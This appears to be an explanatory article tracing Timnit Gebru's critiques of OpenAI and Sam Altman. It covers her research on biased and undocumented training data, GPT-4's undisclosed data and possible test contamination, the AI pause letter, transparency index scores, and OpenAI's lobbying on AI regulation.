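# Timnit Gebru's criticism of OpenAI, Sam Altman and the race to build AGI

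## Gebru and OpenAI before ChatGPT, 2015 to November 2022

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist, born in Ethiopia to an Eritrean family, who studies the harm that artificial intelligence does to people with little say in how it works. She is among the longest-standing critics of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and of its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's stated mission is to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do most or all intellectual tasks at human level or above, benefit everyone. Gebru thinks this mission is misconceived. She has argued that AGI has no proper definition, that OpenAI hides what data its models are trained on, that its leaders' talk of catastrophe is a way of advertising their products, and that the company lobbies for rules that suit it. She made some of these arguments before ChatGPT was released, and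 the earliest, about data, began in work unrelated to OpenAI.

Gebru trained as an electrical engineer, designed audio circuits at Apple and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford in 2017. She became known for *Gender Shades* (2018), a study she wrote with Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Gender Shades* tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. Error rates were as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 percent for white men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). A single average over all faces would have hidden the gap, which arose partly because the training data, the examples a model learns from, contained too few dark faces.

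Gebru worried as much about who was building such systems as about the data. At AI conferences she would see four or five Black people among five to seven thousand attendees. In 2016, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), she co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field. She joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. That job ended in a public dispute in December 2020, and a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies questions that large technology companies have little reason to fund. One of its first projects used satellite images to study how apartheid still divides South African towns. Gebru stressed to Fortune (2022) that the researcher on the project, Raesetje Sefala, had grown up in a township and was studying her own community.

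In September 2026 the Stockholm foundation Right Livelihood named Gebru one of four winners of its annual award, "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Right Livelihood, *2026 Announcement*, 2026). The foundation chose the four from 200 nominations and credited her with exposing harms that AI systems already cause (Associated Press, *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI*, 2026).

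### OpenAI from nonprofit to GPT-3

Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and other backers. They promised to share their research for the common good. The company later broke that promise, according to *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, a Science News review of Karen Hao's history *Empire of AI* (2025). OpenAI's 2018 charter defined its goal, AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it "most" means, or who decides when AGI has been achieved.

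In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm under its own control, with a cap on returns. The first investors could receive at most a hundred times what they had invested, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would therefore limit their returns only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In June 2020 OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3, then the largest of its large language models. Gebru explained to the journalist Julia Angwin that such a model is trained on more or less the whole internet and, given some words, predicts the next one.

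Gebru encountered the thinking behind OpenAI in 2015, the year it was founded. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), a podcast interview, she recalled asking Musk that year why he worried so much about AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. She asked whether climate change was not the existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. We have only her side of the conversation, recalled eleven years later, but it describes a real disagreement. Musk ranked dangers by their worst conceivable outcome, which put a speculative threat to everyone above a certain threat to many. Gebru wanted to start with the damage already being done. As a doctoral student, she also wrote an unpublished paper about the future of AI, in which the dangers were a field with almost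 no Black researchers, a cult of its celebrities, and software that repeats the biases of the police.

### What a datasheet records

Gebru's first constructive proposal came out of her time working with circuits. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the makers of a dataset write a datasheet for it. Every electronic component, however cheap, comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no such custom, even though a flaw in the data can affect a whole system, much as a bad capacitor can.

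Their datasheet is a list of questions about why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and how it will be used, distributed and maintained. Some are dry, such as how many instances the dataset holds and whether any information is missing from them. Others are less comfortable to answer. Did the people whose data it is "consent to the collection and use" of it, and could they later withdraw that consent? Who collected the data, and "how much were crowdworkers paid"? Gebru and her co-authors worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They wanted people to answer by hand, because part of the purpose was to make a dataset's creators think, ideally before they collected any data.

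Gebru and her colleagues conceded that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. It depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in, but it gives outsiders definite claims to check. In 2023, OpenAI would publish no such claims about GPT-4's training data.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" argument

By 2020, language models were being trained on text datasets far larger than any for which someone had filled in a datasheet. Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several colleagues, most of them at Google. The paper surveyed other people's research and reported no new experiment. It criticized the race to build larger models, at Google as well as OpenAI.

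Gebru and her co-authors argued in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that a model trained on a huge amount of text does not necessarily take in every point of view, because a large sample can still be unbalanced. OpenAI had built the training data for GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, from web pages linked by users of the forum Reddit, 67 percent of whom were men. GPT-3 also learned from Wikipedia, where women and girls made up less than 15 percent of contributors. People with poor internet access hardly appear in such data at all. Cleaning the data can worsen the imbalance. Filters meant to remove pornography and racist abuse also removed pages containing "twink", a word that gay men use playfully about themselves, and with them some of the text in which a minority describes itself kindly. Models trained on large amounts of older text also tend to keep the old usage when movements such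 as Black Lives Matter try to change how people talk.

Rolling Stone India cites a test of GPT-2 by researchers in California as evidence that the skew reaches the model's output. When asked to complete a sentence about a person's job, the model made a man a car salesman, a woman a prostitute and a Black man a pimp. Single completions like these show that the associations were in the model, but not how often a user would encounter them.

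The second step of the argument returns to the datasheet. Without a record of what is in the data, nobody can trace a harmful output to its source or hold anyone accountable for it. The draft quoted in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* calls it "inherently risky" to depend on datasets that are too large for anyone to document. The paper recommends setting money aside for documentation and collecting only as much data as that budget will cover. For a company in OpenAI's position, this was close to a request to stop, since GPT-3's selling point was what a model could do when trained on far more text than any team could catalogue. The paper responds to the view that the risk is worth taking by raising the question of who bears it.

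"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also addressed the environmental harm of large language models. It relied on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one language model with an automated search for the best design would emit 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. Their estimate for an ordinary training run of Google's model BERT was 1,438 pounds, nearly as much as one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. The larger estimate has not held up well, as David Patterson, Jeff Dean and colleagues at Google calculated in 2021 that the search had emitted about 3.2 tons. The paper's argument about fairness depends less on that figure. It argued that rich companies and English speakers got most of the benefit from these models, while climate change falls hardest on poorer people. It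 asked why residents of the Maldives should suffer the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language. It also argued that science suffered because researchers and money went to building larger models instead of smaller, carefully chosen datasets.

The last argument gave the paper its title. A "stochastic parrot" is a language model that joins word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. Human readers cannot help looking for a speaker behind fluent prose, so they supply the meaning themselves and trust the text more than they should. The paper's example was a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook in 2017. The site's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and the police arrested him. Someone might have checked the translation if it had been less fluent.

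In 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that most AI researchers thought language models lacked understanding. That claim has become much more contested since, but the other steps in the paper's argument don't depend on it, so critics who attack only the parrot image leave most of the paper unanswered. A system that understood every word could still be trained on skewed, undocumented data and use energy at other people's expense, and readers could still trust it too much.

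### The break with Google

Google used its own model, BERT, in its search engine, and its managers did not want the paper published under the company's name. In November 2020 they told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of all Google employees. Accounts differ on what happened next.

Gebru says the paper had already passed the usual internal approval. She wrote to her manager's manager that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made such reviews more open; otherwise she would discuss a last date of employment after her holiday. She also emailed a group of women at Google Brain, the company's leading AI team, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Her job ended the next day, and she wrote "I was fired" on Twitter on 2 December.

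Dean, then the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru had offered to resign unless Google met her conditions, and that it had declined. He said the authors had allowed only a day for internal review, and that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. His later work on emissions suggests that he had at least one real scientific objection. But the draft had 128 references and did mention some efforts of the kind he meant. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

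The two accounts differ less than the dispute over "fired" and "resigned" suggests. In both, Gebru set conditions and Google refused them, then treated her conditional offer to leave as a resignation and ended her employment on a date she had not chosen. The choice Google gave her may be the most telling detail about its motive. Removing employees' names from the paper would not improve its literature review, but it would distance the company from the paper. Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Dean apologized in 2021 for how the company had handled her exit, and Google changed some of its procedures, but it never released the findings of its internal investigation.

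By May 2022, when Stanford HAI's profile *Timnit Gebru* (2022) appeared, Gebru was arguing that talk of ethical AI achieves little unless the organizations that build AI change.

### The WIRED essay of November 2022

She took it up in an essay for WIRED on 30 November 2022, which happened to be the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and a major funder of work on existential risk from AI. The movement was in trouble that month after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors.

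Gebru argued that a small number of billionaires, many with ties to effective altruism, had funded a particular idea of "AI safety" and the companies that said they were pursuing it. In her view, researchers followed the grants and salaries, so people who might have worked on biased software or underpaid data workers came to treat a future superintelligence as the serious problem, and firms could present building ever larger models as a way of protecting humanity. OpenAI, whose first backers included Musk and Thiel, was a leading example.

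She had disliked effective altruism for years. At a 2023 public discussion with the philosopher Émile Torres, her co-author on what they call the TESCREAL ideologies, she described hearing about an effective altruism conference, more than a decade earlier, where Thiel gave the keynote and urged people to work on AI. The argument she heard, according to Truthdig's transcript, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, was that even a minute chance of extinction by a superintelligent machine outweighs everything else, because so many people could live in the future.

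If the future could hold a quadrillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, a billion lives, far more than any hospital could. Gebru found this ridiculous. Her reaction reflects the serious objection that the conclusion depends entirely on two numbers that nobody can measure and anyone can make larger. Many effective altruists would answer that their case does not rest on tiny odds. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. If he is anywhere near right, the problem is urgent even without counting future people, and the dispute is then about the evidence for his estimate.

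One effective altruist replied to the essay that Gebru was mistaken about motives. She had inferred that investors' financial interests had captured AI safety research because investors in AI also funded it, but the writer denied that those interests had captured it. Either way, the writer thought her own agenda, the environmental, social and economic harms of present systems, was worth exploring. When effective altruists discussed an earlier Twitter thread of hers, one asked for a kind and thoughtful response, while another complained about concessions to someone who would probably never be satisfied.

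Her argument does not strictly depend on bad motives, since sincere donors can bend a field as much as cynical ones by funding one kind of question and leaving others alone. It is harder to say how much they influenced OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, gained influence there in 2017 when it gave OpenAI $30 million and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. But Microsoft, which wanted products, made a first investment more than thirty times as large. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, fits her description better because it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, most of it from Bankman-Fried.

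## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and undisclosed training data, November 2022 to April 2023

ChatGPT, a free chat program built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January 2023. Gebru had worried about language models since 2020 but had not expected them to spread so fast. That month she spoke to Paris Marx on the Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*. She thought the excitement hid such products' reliance on text and pictures taken from the internet without payment, and on people who label data for pennies a task. She calls the unpaid use of other people's work theft, and said the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had hardly dealt with it.

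Gebru repeated her earlier objection to datasets too large to document, this time by comparison with restaurants. A restaurant can't serve a dish and tell the customer that it contains some sugar, some flour and who knows what else. The comparison is a little loose, because the people who most need to know what a language model was trained on are often researchers looking for bias, or writers who want to know whether their books were used, rather than its customers.

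Another of her stories is a better argument for open data. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a fellow at her institute, founded Lesan, a small company that translates a few Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. A possible investor told him that Meta had published a system covering many languages and that Lesan was finished. Hadgu looked at Meta's dataset and found that the data for some of the languages was gibberish. Gebru told the story to show how power is concentrated in a few companies whose claims investors believe, but it also shows why open data matters, since Hadgu could check Meta's claim only because he could see the data.

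### Biased text and the people who filter it

In March 2023 Gebru explained on "60 Minutes" why a model trained on internet text produces bigoted output. "Size doesn't guarantee diversity," she said, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT and large language model bias* (2023). Besides unequal internet access, she blamed harassment, which leads many women and members of underrepresented groups to spend less time online. They therefore write less of the text that models learn from, while the people who bullied them keep writing.

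Companies deal with this partly by building detectors for toxic text, as social media platforms do. Gebru compared the method to whack-a-mole, since it removes harmful content piece by piece and leaves the skewed data unchanged. OpenAI replied that it was working to reduce ChatGPT's biases, would give clearer instructions to the people who review its answers, and would let users customize its behavior. Conservatives were complaining at the time that ChatGPT refused to write a story about why drag queen story hour is bad for children. Their politics differ greatly from Gebru's, but their complaint supports part of her argument, because whoever instructs the reviewers decides which views the product will express. Her comparison somewhat understates what OpenAI's methods can do, because training a model on reviewers' ratings also changes its answers to questions that no reviewer has seen.

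A detector also needs examples of toxic text that people have read and labelled. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had obtained such labels through Sama, a contractor whose workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some of the passages they read described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. On 17 March, at an online event about the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, Gebru said of this harm, "That's one thing I didn't see at all" (VentureBeat, 2023). When she wrote the paper, she had not expected such a surge in machine-written text, or that so many people would have to moderate it. Collecting everything and filtering it later, instead of choosing data carefully at the start, shifted some of the harm to the labellers.

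OpenAI answered the general charge in a footnote to its GPT-4 report, a footnote quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI said its annotators receive "a market wage commensurate with the work they deliver", may refuse unpleasant tasks, and get safeguards such as mandatory breaks and blurred images when the material is disturbing. It did not name the wage, the employer or the country. OpenAI's statement and TIME's figures could both be true, since $2 an hour may be a market wage in Nairobi.

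### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page report, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report says only that the training data included publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other companies. It omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size and listed its five datasets, with the amount of text in each.

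Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended both. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same. On safety, he said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in its early years. According to Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* (2023), he expected that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

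His argument is a serious one against giving away a powerful model or the full recipe for it, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. It applies much less to other details OpenAI withheld, such as the websites in GPT-4's training data, the wages of its labellers and its electricity consumption, because nobody could build the model from those. Competition explains more of the secrecy, since the mixture of data that works best is expensive to discover. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI was simply protecting its place in the market. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic suspected that OpenAI was also hiding its data to make lawsuits harder. Artists had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose training data were public, so people could look up their own pictures.

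Gebru's co-author Emily Bender responded to OpenAI's safety argument by writing on Twitter that the company was ignoring "the most basic risk mitigation strategies" while saying that it worked for humanity's benefit. She and Gebru consider documentation a safety measure because many of the harms they study begin in the data. For example, OpenAI had used classifiers and a list of words to filter erotic text out of GPT-4's training data. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned that crude filters like this also remove gay men's ordinary writing about themselves. OpenAI described the filter but not what it removed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had removed such writing too.

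Sutskever was concerned that people would misuse a capable system, while Bender was concerned about the effects of a biased one in ordinary use. A company could guard against misuse and still publish much of what Bender wanted. OpenAI did promise to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh safety and competition against openness.

### Had GPT-4 seen the exam?

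A language model can do well on a test because it has learned the subject or because the test was in its training data. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and 20 of them were in its training data with their answers. A model that gets all 20 right, and 60 of the other 80, scores 80 percent overall but 75 percent on the questions that are new to it. Nobody can calculate the second figure without knowing which 20 questions were in the training data.

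GPT-4's best-known result was on a simulated bar exam, where it scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10 percent of test takers. OpenAI was more candid about the overlap between its tests and the training data than some of the criticism suggested. It said that GPT-4 had seen a minority of its exam questions during training. To find them, OpenAI searched the training data for exact matches to short stretches of text from each question. It then compared GPT-4's scores with and without the matching questions and reported the lower one. OpenAI also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally got into the training data, and it left its BIG-bench results out of the report.

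Still, a search for exact matches misses questions that somebody has reworded or translated, and nobody outside OpenAI could run a better search. Outsiders had to infer what was in the training data from the model's behavior. Horace He, a software engineer, tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. This suggests that GPT-4 remembered the older problems, although twenty is a small sample and he couldn't check whether they were in the training data.

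Gebru still makes this complaint. In June 2026 she told Scientific American, without naming OpenAI, that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and neglected basic practices such as documentation and keeping a model's training data out of its tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a Stanford-led index, had found six months earlier that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. This supports her on disclosure but doesn't establish that any particular score is inflated, which outsiders can't find out.

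### The reply to the pause letter

About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter opened by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, citing "Stochastic Parrots" first in support.

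This was an odd use of the paper, which had argued that fluent text fools people into seeing an intelligence behind it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing a paper meant only that its authors supported the sentence containing the citation, not the whole letter (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Reuters, 2023), but this paper's authors objected to that sentence.

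On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a reply. They agreed with the letter that people need ways to tell real media from synthetic, such as watermarks, and that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI for everyone. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, 2023). They traced the letter's fear of powerful digital minds to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. They thought it distracted people from harms that companies were already causing: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

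Gebru and her co-authors wanted rules instead of a pause. They argued that companies building AI systems should have to document and disclose their training data and model design, and should be accountable for their products' output. They also said that people should always be able to tell when media is synthetic, and that those most affected, such as migrants at automated borders, artists and the workers who filter output, should have a say.

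The reply was not entirely fair to the letter, which also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs and called for outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI. But the letter proposed no duty to disclose training data and did not mention the people who label it. The two proposals were compatible, and the pause may have needed the disclosure rules. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, complained to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. One obvious measure was the amount of computing used in training, which OpenAI had kept secret. A government could not have enforced a limit set at GPT-4 without first making OpenAI disclose more about the model.

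### How OpenAI scores on transparency

The transparency index, first published in October 2023, provides a way to test the charge of secrecy over time. Its researchers ask 100 questions about a company's leading model and award one point for each adequate disclosure. The questions cover how the company made the model, what the model can do and how people use it. Companies can respond before the scores become final. Because the points are for disclosure and not for good conduct, a company could earn one in the 2024 edition by admitting that it gave its data workers no protection.

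| Edition | OpenAI model | OpenAI's score | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 48 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 | 49 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | o3 | 35 | 41 | 95 |

OpenAI scored fairly well in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), mostly on questions about the finished product. GPT-4 earned every available point for capabilities, but 20 percent of those for data and 14 percent each for labor and computing. The next year Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, judged that saying data came "from the Internet" was not enough to earn credit for disclosing sources. It also gave GPT-4 no points for disclosing the size or copyright status of its training data, or the labellers' wages.

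By 2025 OpenAI's leading model was o3. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored the company on 20 questions about the model's data and gave it one point, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how a website's owner can block it. That helps someone who wants to stop future collection, but it doesn't tell them what OpenAI already has. OpenAI scored zero on nine questions about computing, energy, emissions and water. The researchers also found no outside organization named as having direct access to the data in either 2024 or 2025. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise to share technical details in private.

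Part of the 14-point fall occurred because the researchers changed the index's questions in 2025 and made several of them stricter. OpenAI's rank is better evidence. Wan and colleagues report that it fell from second to second-to-last among the six companies in all three editions. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, and more. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all the questions, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and has less to lose than OpenAI from telling competitors how it builds models. Meta, which lets anyone download its models, scored below OpenAI, and Musk's company xAI scored 14. These results support Gebru's charge against OpenAI, but it also applies to most of the industry.

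### Lawsuits and European law

OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, but The New York Times sued it over the data in December 2023. As evidence that its articles had been used, the newspaper showed GPT-4 reproducing long passages of them almost word for word. OpenAI called this a rare bug and argued that training on public material is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In a separate case brought by authors, court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. OpenAI said it had stopped using them.

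It is less clear whether "theft" is the right word. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The ruling doesn't decide OpenAI's cases, but it suggests that legality often depends on how a company got its copies, which is the kind of information a datasheet records. The size of the settlement also makes Schmidt's suspicion about OpenAI's motive more plausible, but doesn't prove it.

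OpenAI has made a similar complaint itself. In January 2025 it said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. Most of the writers whose work OpenAI collected had no contract with it, but many had a copyright, and it is hard to see why a claim based on contract should count for more than one based on copyright.

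In the January 2023 interview, Gebru also warned that companies were lobbying to exempt general-purpose models from the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. She feared that OpenAI would promote a system that could do anything, tell customers not to use it for anything risky, and leave them with the liability. The final Act did not exempt these models. Since August 2025 it has required their makers to publish a summary of their training data, though models already on the market by then, including o3, have until August 2027. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's accompanying code of practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models.

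The summary is less detailed than what Gebru and her co-authors had asked for. A company must describe its main kinds of data and list the largest websites it has scraped, but it need not list individual works. A newspaper might find its website on the list, but a novelist would probably not learn whether her book was in the data, and a researcher still could not check whether a model had seen the questions on an exam.

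## Altman's Senate testimony and the OpenAI board crisis, May to November 2023

Gebru had asked for more than a published summary of training data. In March 2023 she told CBS News that an agency should check whether AI systems are safe and "actually beneficial", and that she saw no reason to treat this industry so differently from others, such as food and drugs. Drug companies have to run clinical trials and know the side effects. According to People of Color in Tech's *Timnit Gebru On AI Oversight* (2023), she wanted technology companies likewise to say what they had tested and whom their products harm.

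On 16 May Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency too. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he suggests "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. PBS showed him adding that the agency should be able to take a license away. He also wanted federal safety standards and independent audits, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He mentioned models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents as examples of where the threshold might lie. In his written testimony, he asked for "licensing or registration requirements", as Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'* reported. This was a little softer, since registration might only mean that the government knows a model exists.

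Gebru's agency would examine products, including those already on sale, for harm to people, while Altman's would examine only the most capable models. A company would have to satisfy Altman's agency before releasing a model above a capability threshold, much as a drug company must before selling a new drug. Companies would not have to prove anything about models below the threshold, so a person turned down by a biased hiring program would have to show the harm herself.

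An agency built on Gebru's examples could be strict or fairly light, because in the United States a new drug needs approval before anyone can sell it, while most food does not. Clinical trials also test a drug against a named disease. A general chatbot has no such defined use, so somebody would have to decide which uses to test.

### Why Gebru distrusted the industry's version

Six days after the hearing, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (Pringle, 2023) reported on an interview Gebru had given to the Guardian. Gebru said that without external pressure "companies are not just going to self-regulate", and that society needed "something better than just a profit motive". She also argued that describing a tool as so powerful that nobody knows what it will do shifts responsibility from the people who build it for profit to the tool itself. A capability threshold is open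 to the same objection, because it makes a company's duties depend on how powerful its model is rather than on what the company has done with it.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the power of technology companies, said OpenAI's calls for regulation always carried a qualifier that left out everything the company was already selling. On 22 May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published a proposal for governing superintelligence that supports her point. They wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that models below a significant threshold should need no licenses or audits.

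Altman presented the exemption as protection for others, telling the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. GeekWire reported that he said oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That week he also wrote on Twitter that regulatory capture was bad. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes, to its own advantage, the rules or regulators meant to restrain it.

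This is a reasonable answer to the usual complaint about licensing. Mittelsteadt, a policy analyst, told the Washington Examiner that small firms may lack the time or money for the legal process and that open-source developers could suffer badly. That answer helps less with a start-up just below the threshold, which could grow freely until it was nearly good enough to compete with OpenAI and would then need permission to go further. Whether that is a barrier to competition or a sensible precaution depends on how dangerous models at that level are and who sets the level.

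The senators were inclined to let Altman help. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Marc Rotenberg, who runs a policy group on AI and democracy, welcomed Altman's support for legislation but told Democracy Now! that Altman should not be the center of attention, because Gebru and others had raised these problems earlier.

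Blumenthal's proposals at the hearing were closer to Gebru's. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and he thought that holding companies liable for harm might be the most powerful tool.

### OpenAI's lobbying record

In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. The high-risk label would have brought duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, but it gave their makers separate duties. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its comments and that it supported the Act's aims.

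The documents support Gebru's January 2023 warning about lobbying over general-purpose models. They don't prove that OpenAI caused the change, because other companies wanted it too. There is a fair argument for OpenAI's position, since the same model may draft birthday messages on one website and screen job applicants on another. But that position put most of the burden on customers, who knew far less than OpenAI did about how the model was made. A week after telling the Senate that regulation was critical, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark two days later.

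In September 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a series of AI forums that were closed to the public. Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, as did critics including union and civil rights leaders and Deborah Raji, a researcher who had written papers with Gebru.

OpenAI's response to a California bill in 2024 was a better test of Altman's Senate testimony. The bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It exempted nearly every small developer, as Altman had asked, and required no license. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that rules for such models should come from the federal government and that a state law would drive companies away. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with federal officials. On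 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He favored a single, light federal approach.

That answer is hard to reconcile with his request two years earlier for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. He may have changed his mind, or feared Chinese competition more by then. The administration had also changed, and a chief executive gains little by asking a hostile one for a regulator. Still, OpenAI had opposed the state bill by arguing that the federal government should act, and Altman then opposed the strongest action it could take.

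Brockman, OpenAI's president, pledged his own money to Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025 to oppose what its backers see as a patchwork of restrictive state laws. He later withdrew the pledge. The group has supported candidates of both parties, including five House Democrats in a single week, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said that public fear had made it untenable for technology executives to oppose all regulation, so each was now trying to get into "the driver's seat".

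Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* that by August 2026 the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. On 29 September, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to announce voluntary safety standards that they had signed, according to Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Under Altman's 2023 plan, a company that broke the rules could have lost its license, whereas breaking a voluntary standard can at most harm its reputation.

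On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further and proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026). Laboratories would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This revives the 2023 threshold and could restrain OpenAI's most valuable future products, so it is not obviously a bid for lenient rules. But the suggested measure came from OpenAI's own chief scientist, and unless a government enforces the agreement, laboratories can abandon it whenever they want.

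### Capture and liability

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview of 1 October, Gebru said that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture.

A voluntary standard does not by itself protect a company from a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California for wrongful death and defective design, using law much older than ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and said their son had misused the product. If OpenAI had been following an industry standard, it could have cited that as evidence of reasonable care, but the parents could still have sued. To escape liability through self-regulation, companies would also need something like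 immunity or a federal law that overrides state law.

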